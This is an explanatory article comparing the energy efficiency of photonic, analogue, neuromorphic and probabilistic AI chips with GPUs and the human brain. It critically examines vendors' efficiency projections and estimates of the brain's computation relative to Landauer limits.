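*An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes PACE, a 64 × 64 optical processor built by Lightelligence. PACE completes a matrix multiplication in about 3 nanoseconds. Kalinin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a computer from 16 tiny lamps, a mask and analogue electronics. Signals circulate through it until they settle on an answer. Each round takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the signals are not converted to digital form between rounds. Kalinin and colleagues project that a larger version would perform 5 × 10^14 operations per joule.

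The chips measured in 2026 are smaller. *LightIN* reports 4 × 4 matrix multiplications at 1.875 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, or 1.1 × 10^12 operations per joule, with 6.22-bit precision. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor with nine inputs and three outputs that fits in a standard rack unit and runs networks from ordinary AI software.

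Five questions help in judging these figures, and they apply equally to electronic accelerators.

1. What did the measurement include? In Microsoft's digit-recognition test, the optical machine held 256 of the network's weights in its basic version, while a digital computer handled the other 12,704. Lightmatter's 78 watts are for the processor, but its servers also contain two conventional host processors.

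2. What was the precision? In the model used by Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, each extra bit doubles the energy of a converter. PACE has an average accuracy of 7.61 bits, but its inputs are single bits, light or dark.

3. What was the task? Handwritten digits are easy to recognise. Language models rely on attention, a step that multiplies two sets of numbers which both change with the text. Interferometer meshes suit this badly. Zhu and colleagues note that merely calculating the settings for a 12 × 12 matrix can take 1.5 milliseconds. Taichi, a chip presented by researchers at Tsinghua University in 2024, relies partly on diffraction through fixed structures, and weights built in this way are harder still to change.

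4. Did anyone measure it? Microsoft's projection is for a machine with 100 million weights, about 400,000 times as many as the one it built. Zhu and colleagues found that one optical design beat NVIDIA's B200 on efficiency, but only in simulation, and Zhu had helped to invent the design. A reviewer quoted in Lightelligence's *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026) observed that optimistic extrapolation from small demonstrations is common in the field. The reviewer praised PACE because its data came from the complete system.

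5. What was the comparison? Microsoft's projected advantage of over a hundredfold uses the GPUs of 2025. Against Rubin at 8 bits it is already down to 66-fold, and the optical machine does not yet exist. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that PACE solves a type of optimisation problem 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. GPUs are designed to do many large multiplications at once, so a contest to finish one small problem quickly puts them at a disadvantage. The result also concerns speed, not energy.

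Of these machines, only Lightmatter's has run standard networks at a useful size with a published power figure, and it was less efficient than the electronic chips of its time. No law of physics rules out the projected efficiencies, so they may still be reached, but that would require much larger matrices, better converters and weights that rarely change.

### Why optics is weak per gram

Ordinary waveguides cannot confine light to a space much smaller than its wavelength. The infrared light in most optical chips has a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, or about 0.45 micrometres inside silicon, while neighbouring transistors are about 0.05 micrometres apart. Practical optical components are larger still, because light must travel some distance through a material for a small change in that material to have enough effect on it. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues allow 500 to 4,000 square micrometres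 for each weight.

At the density of 10^10 transistors per square centimetre that Zhu and colleagues give for modern CMOS, a 900-square-micrometre optical weight takes up the space of 90,000 transistors, enough for about 240 simple 4-bit multipliers. Zhu and colleagues argue that component density is a poor guide to speed because one waveguide can carry many wavelengths at once. Using twelve wavelengths at five times the clock rate would multiply throughput by 60. That would narrow the gap in arithmetic, but each line also needs a laser, a modulator, a detector, an amplifier and converters, which together occupy about a third of a square millimetre. Lightmatter's chip performs 0.047 trillion operations per second per square millimetre, compared with 1.55 trillion for an analogue electronic chip from IBM.

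Storing weights optically is a bigger problem for a small device. Kalinin and colleagues expect a module about 4 centimetres across to hold 4 million weights, with separate modules for positive and negative values. A model with 8 billion weights, which Taalas fits on one chip, would need 4,000 modules. These would fill about 250 litres if each were a cube.

### Optical links

Light has a stronger advantage in carrying data than in doing arithmetic. An ordinary wire's losses grow with its length, but an optical link uses most of its energy at its two ends, so a longer link uses little more energy. Optical links also avoid the main weaknesses of optical arithmetic. A link carrying digital data can use just two levels of light, so it needs no high-precision converters. It stores no weights, and it needs bulky components only at its ends.

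Companies have followed this reasoning. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that Lightmatter's recent products are overwhelmingly for connecting chips. One of them, the Passage M1000, carries 114 trillion bits per second, so saving one picojoule per bit saves 114 watts. Lightmatter says that data movement would limit a system even if arithmetic took almost no energy. Ding and Diep (2025), in *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators*, describe a product from their employer, Celestial AI, that uses optical links to give many processors access to up to 32 terabytes of shared memory.

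These links would mainly help large installations, where data travel between chips and racks. They do not reduce the energy a memory chip uses internally to read a bit. In a small device with memory bonded directly to the processor, data may travel such a short distance that converting them to light and back could take more energy than sending them over a wire.

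## Neuromorphic, analogue and probabilistic chips

Several kinds of electronic chip also depart from the usual pattern of fetching numbers and multiplying them with digital logic. Vendors describe many of them as brain-like or physics-based, but they save energy in different ways.

- **Spiking chips**, also called neuromorphic chips, imitate the signalling of nerve cells. Each artificial neuron does nothing until a signal arrives, so a mostly silent network uses little energy.
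- **In-memory chips** multiply numbers in the place where they store the weights, so they do not have to fetch the weights. Many of them are analogue.
- **Probabilistic chips**, which some makers call thermodynamic, use electrical noise to produce random samples that an ordinary processor would have to calculate.

### Multiplying with currents

An analogue in-memory chip has a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell's conductance, or how easily current passes through it, represents a weight, and the voltage on each row represents an input. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up in the column wire. For example, inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts across cells of 30 and 50 microsiemens in one column give 6 + 5 = 11 microamperes.

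The cells can be memristors, components whose resistance can be set by a voltage pulse and stays set without power. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design study, lists variation between devices and voltage loss along the wires as the main limits of such an array. A cell with 16 levels stores 4 bits, and its conductance can differ from its target by at most about 3% of the full range. With 256 levels it stores 8 bits, but the tolerance falls to 0.2%.

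### Why each extra bit takes four times the energy

Suppose a circuit represents a number as the voltage on a capacitor of capacitance C, up to a maximum of V. Thermal motion makes the voltage fluctuate by about √(kT/C).

1. A precision of b bits needs 2^b levels, spaced V/2^b apart.
2. Rounding to the nearest level causes a typical error of the spacing divided by √12. If the thermal noise is to be no larger than this, √(kT/C) ≤ V/(2^b × √12).
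3. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives CV² ≥ 12 kT × 4^b.

Each added bit quadruples CV², the energy the supply delivers to charge the capacitor. The same rule applies to averaging repeated readings and counting photons. *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* (2026) gives an example for addition. When thermal noise sets the limit, going from 8 to 16 bits multiplies the energy of an analogue addition by 65,536, but only doubles that of a digital addition. The energy of a digital multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so it roughly quadruples.

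The table compares the two for one multiply-accumulate at 300 kelvin. The digital column starts from the 0.25 picojoules that Manohararajah and Thangarasa simulated for 8 bits and applies the square rule. The converter column assumes an array 128 cells wide. It starts from the 4 picojoules that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues give for an 8-bit conversion in each direction and doubles that for every extra bit.

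| Bits | Analogue noise limit | Converters | Analogue total | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 pJ | 0.004 pJ | 0.004 pJ | 0.06 pJ |
| 8 | 0.003 pJ | 0.06 pJ | 0.07 pJ | 0.25 pJ |
| 10 | 0.05 pJ | 0.25 pJ | 0.30 pJ | 0.38 pJ |
| 12 | 0.8 pJ | 1.0 pJ | 1.8 pJ | 0.55 pJ |
| 16 | 210 pJ | 16 pJ | 230 pJ | 1.0 pJ |

Without counting converters, digital arithmetic starts to use less energy than analogue between 11 and 12 bits. Including them lowers the crossover to between 10 and 11 bits. If the analogue circuit used 100 times the energy of the noise limit, the crossover would be between 7 and 8 bits. The survey *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018) likewise finds analogue circuits attractive at low precision and less efficient than digital ones at high precision. Analogue circuits may also take up more area, according to the survey, because they usually can't use the smallest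 transistors.

Some parts of a network need more precision than others. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021) therefore proposes hardware that a program can set to use more energy for the multiplications most sensitive to noise.

### The price of an exact sum

Designers can avoid much of the fourfold growth in energy with each added bit by splitting numbers into pieces. Three 4-bit analogue units that pass carries to each other use energy proportional to 3 × 4^4 = 768, compared with 4^12, or nearly 17 million, for a single 12-bit unit. But each piece's result must be converted separately.

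*Newton* (2018), a study of analogue accelerators, describes an array with 128 rows, 1-bit inputs and 2-bit cells. The largest column sum is 128 × 3 = 384, which requires a 9-bit converter. A 16-bit weight takes up eight columns, and a 16-bit input arrives one bit at a time over 16 rounds. Multiplying 128 pairs of numbers and adding the products therefore takes 8 × 16 = 128 conversions, or one per multiplication. At 8 picojoules per 9-bit conversion, that is about eight times the energy of digital arithmetic. With 4-bit numbers, the array needs only one conversion for every 16 multiplications, or 0.5 picojoules per multiplication, but this is still about eight times the energy of 4-bit digital arithmetic.

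The array in the table uses much less energy because it rounds each sum to b bits instead of keeping it exact. Converters slower than the billion-sample-per-second type assumed here would also use less energy.

Even an exact array could save energy overall when a model serves few users, because conversion uses 0.5 picojoules, while NVIDIA's Rubin chip uses about 26 picojoules to fetch a 4-bit weight.

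### IBM's NorthPole: digital and close to memory

Digital chips can also keep weights next to the arithmetic. IBM's NorthPole, a research chip, has 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory, enough to keep a network's weights and intermediate results on the chips while the network runs. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that performs 1.15 × 10^17 4-bit operations per second at 30 kilowatts. That is 3.8 × 10^12 operations per joule, about a third of the Rubin rack's peak, from chips made with a much older 12-nanometre process.

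An 8-billion-weight language model, fine-tuned to use 4-bit weights, matched the average accuracy of the 16-bit original on 19 tests. The 4-bit model needed 84 cards and produced 10,341 tokens per second for 28 users while drawing 10.0 kilowatts. Each token therefore took 0.97 joules, compared with at most 0.15 joules on Taalas's chip, which has a similar-sized model built into it.

Much of this energy has little to do with arithmetic. The six host servers draw 3.7 kilowatts even when idle. The cards work in a chain of about 80 stages, so with only 28 users, most of the cards are waiting at any moment. The chain can't take more users because the chips have no room for more conversations of this length (2,048 tokens). In an earlier test with a 3-billion-weight model, 16 cards produced 28,356 tokens per second at 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token, excluding the server.

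The system is also bulky. Its 84 chips total 67,200 square millimetres, 82 times the area of Taalas's single chip. The full rack weighs 730 kilograms and performs 1.6 × 10^11 operations per second per gram, about a seventh of the per-gram figure for NVIDIA's GB200 rack at its advertised sparse peak.

### Intel's Loihi 2

Loihi 2 is a digital spiking chip with 120 cores, each with its own memory and up to 8,192 neurons. The cores send each other only non-zero messages. Intel's largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point, combines 1,152 chips and can hold about a billion neurons and 128 billion connections.

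Loihi 2 is very energy-efficient on small control tasks. *All On-Board* (2026) reports training a network on the chip to balance a pole on a moving cart. Loihi 2 used less than a thousandth of the energy of a laptop processor, because it drew about 600 times less power and updated each weight 2.8 times faster. A data-centre GPU also used about a thousand times as much energy as Loihi 2, but it ran different software at a different precision, and a network this small leaves most of a GPU idle.

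Language models are a harder test. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapted a model with 370 million weights that uses ternary weight matrices and replaces attention with a running summary of the text. The model was spread over 24 chips and compared with conventional hardware serving one user. A Jetson, NVIDIA's small computer for robots and similar devices, ran a conventional transformer of about the same size.

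| Energy per token, in millijoules | Writing, 1,000 tokens | Writing, 16,000 tokens | Reading, 1,000 tokens | Reading, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 405 | 405 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Jetson, conventional model | 719 | 1,200 | 7.8 | 11.5 |
| H100, same model as Loihi 2 | 10,100 | 9,800 | 5.3 | 0.9 |

The comparison with the H100 makes Loihi 2 look better at generating text than it is. The H100 produced only about 13 tokens per second, which suggests software delays left it mostly idle. In Manohararajah and Thangarasa's test, NVIDIA's newer B300 used 994 millijoules per token for a model more than four times as large. Even when serving a single user, the B300 used about half as much energy per weight as Loihi 2.

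The Jetson is a closer match for Loihi 2, but it ran its model at 16 bits, while the Loihi 2 version used 8-bit weights. The Loihi 2 measurements also exclude the layers that convert words to numbers and back, which would need about seven more chips. The original version of the model adapted for Loihi 2 averaged 39.6% on six language tests, against 51.1% for a conventional model with 500 million weights.

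The researchers, some of whom work at Intel, had first estimated from a single chip that writing would take 59 millijoules per token. The measured figure for 24 chips was seven times higher. They expect further optimisation to bring it close to the estimate, but the gap shows that extrapolating from one chip to a system is risky.

### Random samples from noise

Many probabilistic chips are built from p-bits, circuits that fluctuate between 0 and 1. An input voltage sets the share of time each p-bit spends at 1. Connected p-bits influence each other, so the group settles into some patterns more often than others. A designer can choose the connections so that the likely patterns are good solutions to an optimisation problem or resemble the images in a training set.

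Other designs use continuously varying voltages instead of bits. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) describes one that uses noise to draw samples from bell-shaped distributions and to do linear algebra. Companies have begun making such chips. One is Normal Computing's CN101, which the British research agency ARIA presented in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026).

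Generating random numbers on a GPU takes a lot of energy. In a test reported in *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026), an NVIDIA A100 produced 3.56 billion random numbers per joule, or 280 picojoules each. The start-up Extropic has measured about 3.5 × 10^-16 joules per random bit in its own circuit, about 800,000 times less. That is still about 120,000 times the Landauer bound, so a chip described as "thermodynamic" does not necessarily work near the thermodynamic limit.

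The savings are smaller for whole machines. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) describes a working machine built from FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. On optimisation problems, it reached its target 17 times faster than a GPU and used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy. A smaller version used less than 2% of the GPU's energy on a different set of problems. Chips designed for the purpose should do better than FPGAs, but those gains are still projections.

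### Extropic's factor of 10,000

In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (2025), Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, mostly at Extropic, estimate that a chip of p-bits could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. This is the best-known claim for this kind of hardware. Extropic had built and measured the random-bit circuit, but it simulated the image generator on GPUs, so *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) is wrong to describe the estimate as a result from manufactured hardware.

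The task was to generate small images of clothing in which every pixel is either black or white. The model starts with random bits and cleans them up in up to eight stages. Each stage uses a grid of 4,900 p-bits, most of them connected to 12 others, which the chip would update 250 times. Jelinčič and colleagues calculate that each stage would use about 1.6 nanojoules, or 13 nanojoules for an image that takes eight stages.

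The 2025 paper says that its estimate is almost certainly too low for a complete device, and that such estimates usually agree with detailed designs to within a factor of ten. Extropic's later estimate for its Z1 chip is 13 femtojoules (1.3 × 10^-14 joules) per sample, compared with about 2 femtojoules in the paper. If both figures cover the same work, the higher figure alone would reduce the advantage to about 1,500-fold.

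The 10,000-fold advantage also depends on the GPU used for comparison. The estimates assume an A100 running at its peak 32-bit speed, which gives 4.9 × 10^10 operations per joule. This favours the A100, which used 1.5 to 4 times more energy than estimated when the researchers measured it on one type of image model. But Rubin's peak efficiency is 36 times as high at 16 bits and about 300 times as high at 4 bits. If the conventional image generator ran at Rubin's peak and kept its quality at those precisions, the advantage would fall to about 280-fold at 16 bits or 30-fold at 4 bits.

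The larger uncertainty is whether the method works for harder tasks. In the simulations, adding p-bits improved the images only if each p-bit also had more connections. Jelinčič and colleagues say it would be "naive" to expect a layout chosen for easy wiring to model arbitrarily complex data. They propose combining p-bits with a conventional network. In a first test on small colour photographs, the combination matched a conventional image generator ten times the size of its own conventional network.

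### A language model for a probabilistic chip

In September 2026, Extropic's *Z1T* applied the approach to text with a small transformer-like model that divides its work between Z1 chips and an FPGA. Extropic projects that the model would use 0.29 microjoules per token, against 40.9 for an H100 working at 10% of its peak speed, a 139-fold advantage. At full speed, the H100 would need 4.1 microjoules, and the advantage would be 14-fold.

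These figures exclude the last step, which scores every possible next token. Running that step on the FPGA raises the total to 136 microjoules, with more than 99% of the system's energy used for it. The H100 would also have to perform this step, so the overall saving would depend almost entirely on which processor handled it.

The comparison also assumes that the H100 multiplies by every zero in the model. Each output in Z1T depends on four inputs, but the H100 calculation includes all of them, which means 128 times as many multiplications in a layer with 512 inputs. A fairer comparison would run a smaller, fully connected network of the same quality on the H100. Extropic's own experiments suggest that fully connected networks learn more per operation than sparse ones.

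The fourfold rule for precision also applies to probabilistic chips. Z1 represents a continuous value by averaging random bits, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many samples. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware* lists early access to Z1 cards for 2027, so measurements to test the projections may follow soon.

### Why dense transformers gain least

An event-driven chip saves energy by skipping inputs that are zero. If only 5% of a layer's inputs are active, it performs a twentieth of the operations. Each operation may take more energy than on an ordinary chip, because a message has to carry an address as well as a value. If each operation takes five times as much energy, the chip saves energy only when fewer than 20% of the inputs are active. Data from a sound or motion sensor that sends no signal most of the time can easily meet this condition.

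In a typical dense transformer, nearly every input to a layer is non-zero, and every weight in the layer contributes to every token. Zero weights can be skipped, but in the model that Abreu and colleagues ran, only 35% of the ternary weights were zero, so skipping them saves at most about a third of the additions. Recording the positions of the non-zero weights would take 7.5 times as much memory as storing the whole matrix.

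Dense layers also need many connections. Linking 10,000 values to 10,000 others takes 100 million, while each p-bit in Z1 has 16. Conventional image generators have a similar problem, because they rely on links between distant parts of the network. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference* reports that removing these links made the images markedly worse.

Dense transformers suit GPUs unusually well because their multiplications follow a regular pattern and batching removes much of the advantage of storing weights next to the arithmetic units.

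### Did algorithms evolve to fit the GPU?

Advocates reply that this comparison favours GPUs. Extropic's *thermodynamic computing from zero to one* argues that engineers designed GPUs for graphics, and researchers then developed AI methods that ran well on them. Jelinčič and colleagues call this the "hardware lottery". If another kind of chip had been common, researchers might have found different algorithms that did the same work with less energy.

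The argument is plausible, but it does not show that such algorithms exist. To support it, researchers would have to train one model for the new chip and another for a GPU until they performed equally well on a demanding task, then measure the energy each complete system uses. They would also have to repeat the test at several model sizes, since a method that works with a million weights may fail with a trillion.

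The evidence so far is mixed. The model that Abreu and colleagues adapted scored 39.6% on average, compared with 41.1% for a transformer of the same size from the same earlier study, so removing attention and ordinary multiplication caused only a small loss at that scale. But the new model also reduced the GPU's energy use. When reading 16,000-token texts, the H100 used 3.8 millijoules per token with the transformer and 0.9 with the new model, less than the 3.7 that Loihi 2 used.

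## How close the human brain is to the limits

The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. It shows that a device of this size and power can do science, write and plan, so people often compare AI hardware with it. How close the brain comes to the limits depends on how many operations it performs, which nobody knows, and on whether the limits are set by physical law or by a particular technology.

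### How much computing would match a brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. Working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating the number.

The method he trusts most counts the brain's signals. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes, and between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes cross synapses each second. If one FLOP captures the effect of each crossing, the brain's work takes 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Allowing 100 FLOP per crossing, to cover learning and the processing inside a neuron's branches, raises this to between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

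A model must also calculate when each of about 10^11 neurons fires. The simplest rule, at one FLOP per neuron every 10 milliseconds, needs 10^13 FLOP/s. A standard model of the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane needs about 10^17 FLOP/s.

These figures could be much too low. One group trained a neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single, very detailed simulated neuron. The network needed 10^7 FLOP per millisecond, which scales to 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. The figures could also be much too high, because counting a machine's parts is a poor guide to how much useful work it does. When Carlsmith applies the same method to NVIDIA's V100 chip, counting one FLOP per transistor per clock tick, he gets 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual speed.

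Another method scales up from a task that computers already do. A network that classifies photographs about as well as people do needs 10^10 FLOP/s to handle ten images a second. Carlsmith guesses what share of the visual cortex does similar work, and how much more computing a network would need to fully match human vision. The results range from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but he calls the inputs "very made-up". He also cites an estimate of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which compares how much data the brain and supercomputers move. The last method uses the Landauer bound to get an upper figure of about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

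Carlsmith concludes that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is plausibly enough to perform the human brain's tasks, that 10^15 is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. These are estimates of what would suffice, so a better algorithm could do the same tasks with fewer operations, regardless of how the brain works.

### Brain against chip

Dividing each figure by 20 watts gives operations per joule. NVIDIA's Rubin chip performs 1.5 × 10^13 dense 4-bit operations per joule at its peak.

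| FLOP/s assumed to match the brain | Brain's operations per joule | Compared with Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 1/30 |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 3 times |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 330 times |
| 7 × 10^21 | 3.5 × 10^20 | 23 million times |

The ranking reverses at about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's plausible range. Claims that the brain is far more efficient than a chip, or that chips have overtaken it, therefore depend on how many operations per second the brain performs, which the evidence does not settle.

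The comparison also depends on how the chip is used. Rubin reaches its peak only when it serves many users at once, whereas a brain serves one. In Manohararajah and Thangarasa's test of a small model, NVIDIA's B300 performed about 7 × 10^9 operations per joule when writing replies for a single user. Even if the brain performs only 10^13 FLOP/s, it is 70 times as efficient as the B300 was in that test.

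The comparison by mass is similarly uncertain. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs 7 × 10^11 operations per second per gram, about two-thirds of the 1.1 × 10^12 for NVIDIA's GB200 rack at its advertised sparse peak. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, it performs about 60 times as many operations per gram as the rack.

A brain cannot work without a body, just as a chip cannot work without a power supply and cooling. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses 20% of its energy. Counting the whole body divides the brain's operations per joule by five and its operations per gram by fifty.

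### Where the energy goes

Cells get their energy from ATP, a molecule they make using glucose and oxygen. Each ATP molecule releases about 25 kT of energy when a cell uses it. Carlsmith cites rough estimates that 40% of the brain's energy goes to maintenance, such as building proteins, instead of signalling. In grey matter, where most synapses are, maintenance takes about 25%.

Most of the rest is used at or between synapses. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) compared the cortex's energy use with its synapse density as animals grew. Both changed a great deal, but the energy per synapse stayed almost constant. In primates it was 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per second, or 4 to 7 million kT. If a synapse receives one spike per second, each spike uses roughly 6 to 10 million times the Landauer bound.

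Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, divided the cortex's energy budget differently, attributing only 0.1 watts to computation and 3.5 watts, 35 times as much, to long-distance communication. This can be consistent with synapses using most of the energy, because a synapse both delivers a message and takes part in the calculation that follows, so its energy use can be counted as either communication or computation. Levy and Calvert estimate that even the computation is less efficient than the ideal by a factor of 10^8.

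The 0.1-watt figure isn't comparable with the chip figures, which include the energy used by wires and memory. Dividing 10^15 operations per second by 0.1 watts instead of 20 raises the brain's apparent efficiency 200-fold.

Chips also use far more energy to move data than to compute with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, about 64,000 times as much. With modern stacked memory, the ratio would still be about 22,000.

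### What the Landauer bound allows

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing a bit releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second, the basis for Carlsmith's upper figure.

This is a firm limit on erasures but not on FLOP/s, because a brain that computed reversibly could perform many operations while erasing few bits. To turn the erasure limit into a limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, Carlsmith assumes that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce it.

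The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel told him they expected something like this to be true. Kaplan reasoned that computing systems seldom do much with a bit before erasing it. Riedel gave the example of vision, where trillions of photons reach the eye and the brain has to reduce them to an answer such as whether to dodge a flying rock to the left or the right, discarding nearly all the information.

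Kaplan doubts that anything as large and warm as the brain computes reversibly, especially since the brain relies on diffusion, which always increases entropy. Riedel observed that reversible logic is hardly worth its overhead in a machine that already loses thousands of kT per operation, because the other losses would far exceed the saving. The brain loses much more than that, with a single spike in the cortex dissipating 10^10 to 10^11 kT, though it may reach thousands of synapses.

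David Wolpert expects the Landauer method to overestimate the brain's computation substantially, because a neuron sends a single bit using very complicated machinery that is probably far from any theoretical limit. Michael Frank, more cautious, sees no sign that evolution has moved toward what designers of reversible computers are trying to build, but he thinks some processes in the brain may be close to reversible and contribute to its computing.

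The hardware arguments are more convincing. They rest on measured losses in neurons and, as Carlsmith notes, hardly use Landauer's principle. They also suggest a much lower ceiling. The AI researcher Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful work as one FLOP. A 20-watt brain can use at most 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, so this would limit it to the equivalent of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

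### How a calculation can put the brain at 1.26 times the bound

By contrast, Ma and Guo (2025) calculate in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum, an efficiency of 79%.

Their model stores information in repeating patterns of spikes, and its capacity depends on how finely neurons can distinguish moments in time. Ma and Guo set this to the Planck time, 5 × 10^-44 seconds, although spikes last about a millisecond. They also assume that small groups of neurons combine into larger groups in several layers. This gives a memory of 7.48 × 10^18 bytes. They then suppose that the brain goes through all of this memory every 50 milliseconds and count every 192 bits (two 64-bit inputs and a 64-bit output) as one operation, for a total of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Finally, they charge each operation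 with erasing 128 bits:

(6.24 × 10^18 per second) × 128 × (2.97 × 10^-21 J) = 2.37 W

An earlier estimate puts the brain's power for computing and communication at about 3 watts, hence the ratio of 1.26. Changing the way of counting changes the result enormously, with the same 3 watts in every row:

| Assumption | Landauer minimum | Actual power ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.37 W | 1.26 |
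| 64 bits erased per operation instead of 128 | 1.19 W | 2.5 |
| Ma and Guo's own conservative memory estimate, 8.24 × 10^15 bytes | 0.0026 W | 1,150 |
| Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, with 8 bits erased per operation | 0.000024 W | 130,000 |

Ma and Guo think the published figure supports their model because it is close to the bound. But the bound comes from the model, so it cannot confirm the model. If the memory estimate had been 30% larger, the same calculation would have shown the brain violating the second law.

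### Cannell's case that the brain is near a limit

Jacob Cannell makes a more careful argument for the brain's efficiency in *Brain Efficiency*. He argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the technology limit for a machine of its size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had claimed instead that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires, because neurons pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of their branches. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step of Cannell's argument, and Cannell replied in the comments.

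Cannell puts the energy of a reliable bit at about 1 electronvolt, because thermal noise flips weaker signals too often. The reply points out that Frank, one of his sources for this, assumed the machine throws away the whole signal energy whenever it erases a bit. A machine that recovered this energy would have to lose only kT ln 2, or 0.018 electronvolts, per erased bit. Cannell answers that brains and all conventional computers throw the energy away.

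He is right about conventional computers, but wrong to say that kT ln 2 applies only to erasures that take almost forever and fail half the time. The feedback-trap experiment came close to kT ln 2 with reliable erasures, and erasure in small devices need not be very slow.

Cannell treats each synapse as an analogue multiplier whose signal consists of many charged particles. Each particle is unreliable, so precision requires large numbers of them. He calculates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts each, and notes that roughly this many ions cross the membrane when a real synapse receives a signal. For the whole brain, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.

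Assuming 8 bits of analogue precision per synapse instead of 5 multiplies the number of particles needed by 64, because each extra bit takes four times as many. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for average synapses, but argues that the most precise synapses dominate the total.

*The Brain is Not Close* objects that the multiplication need not be analogue. Discarding two 8-bit numbers after a digital multiplication erases at most 16 bits, so the minimum energy is below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's synapse. Cannell calls this nonsense because it leaves out the multiplying circuit.

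For conventional hardware, counting the bits that the circuit erases supports Cannell. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient conventional digital designs erase 512 bits in an 8-bit multiplication, which comes to about 500 electronvolts at 1 electronvolt per bit. Cannell also assumes that each switch needs about ten short pieces of wire, each of which loses a similar amount of energy. That would bring the total to about 5,600 electronvolts, almost the same as his figure for a synapse. The reply's figure requires a reversible multiplier that clears its intermediate results without erasing them.

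Wires are therefore central to the dispute. Cannell models a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which loses 0.1 to 1 electronvolt for every bit that passes. This predicts losses of 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and the upper figure agrees well with real wires on chips. The brain has roughly one million kilometres of axons and dendrites (the fibres that carry signals out of and into neurons). These carry about 10 bits per second, so the upper figure implies a total loss of about 1 watt. Levy and Calvert's estimate of 3.5 watts for communication in the cortex is only a few times higher.

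According to the reply, moving a bit has no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Light and superconductors can also carry signals with little loss, and somebody may invent another method. Cannell considers optical parts too large for short connections and superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future. When a commenter suggested using optical links for all but the shortest connections on a chip, Cannell estimated that this might save a factor of two.

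Cannell's wire model describes a common engineering practice well, but it is not a physical law, even for ordinary metal wires. By the CV² formula, a typical chip wire at 0.1 volts would lose about 2 femtojoules per millimetre, a fifth of what his model predicts. He also says that recovering signal energy from electronic wires requires superconductors, but adiabatic circuits such as Vaire's test chip do it without them.

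| Step | Cannell's minimum for conventional machines | Minimum under physical law |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit | 1 eV | 0.018 eV |
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers | About 6,000 eV | Below 0.32 eV |
| Move one bit a millimetre | 100,000 to 1,000,000 eV | None |

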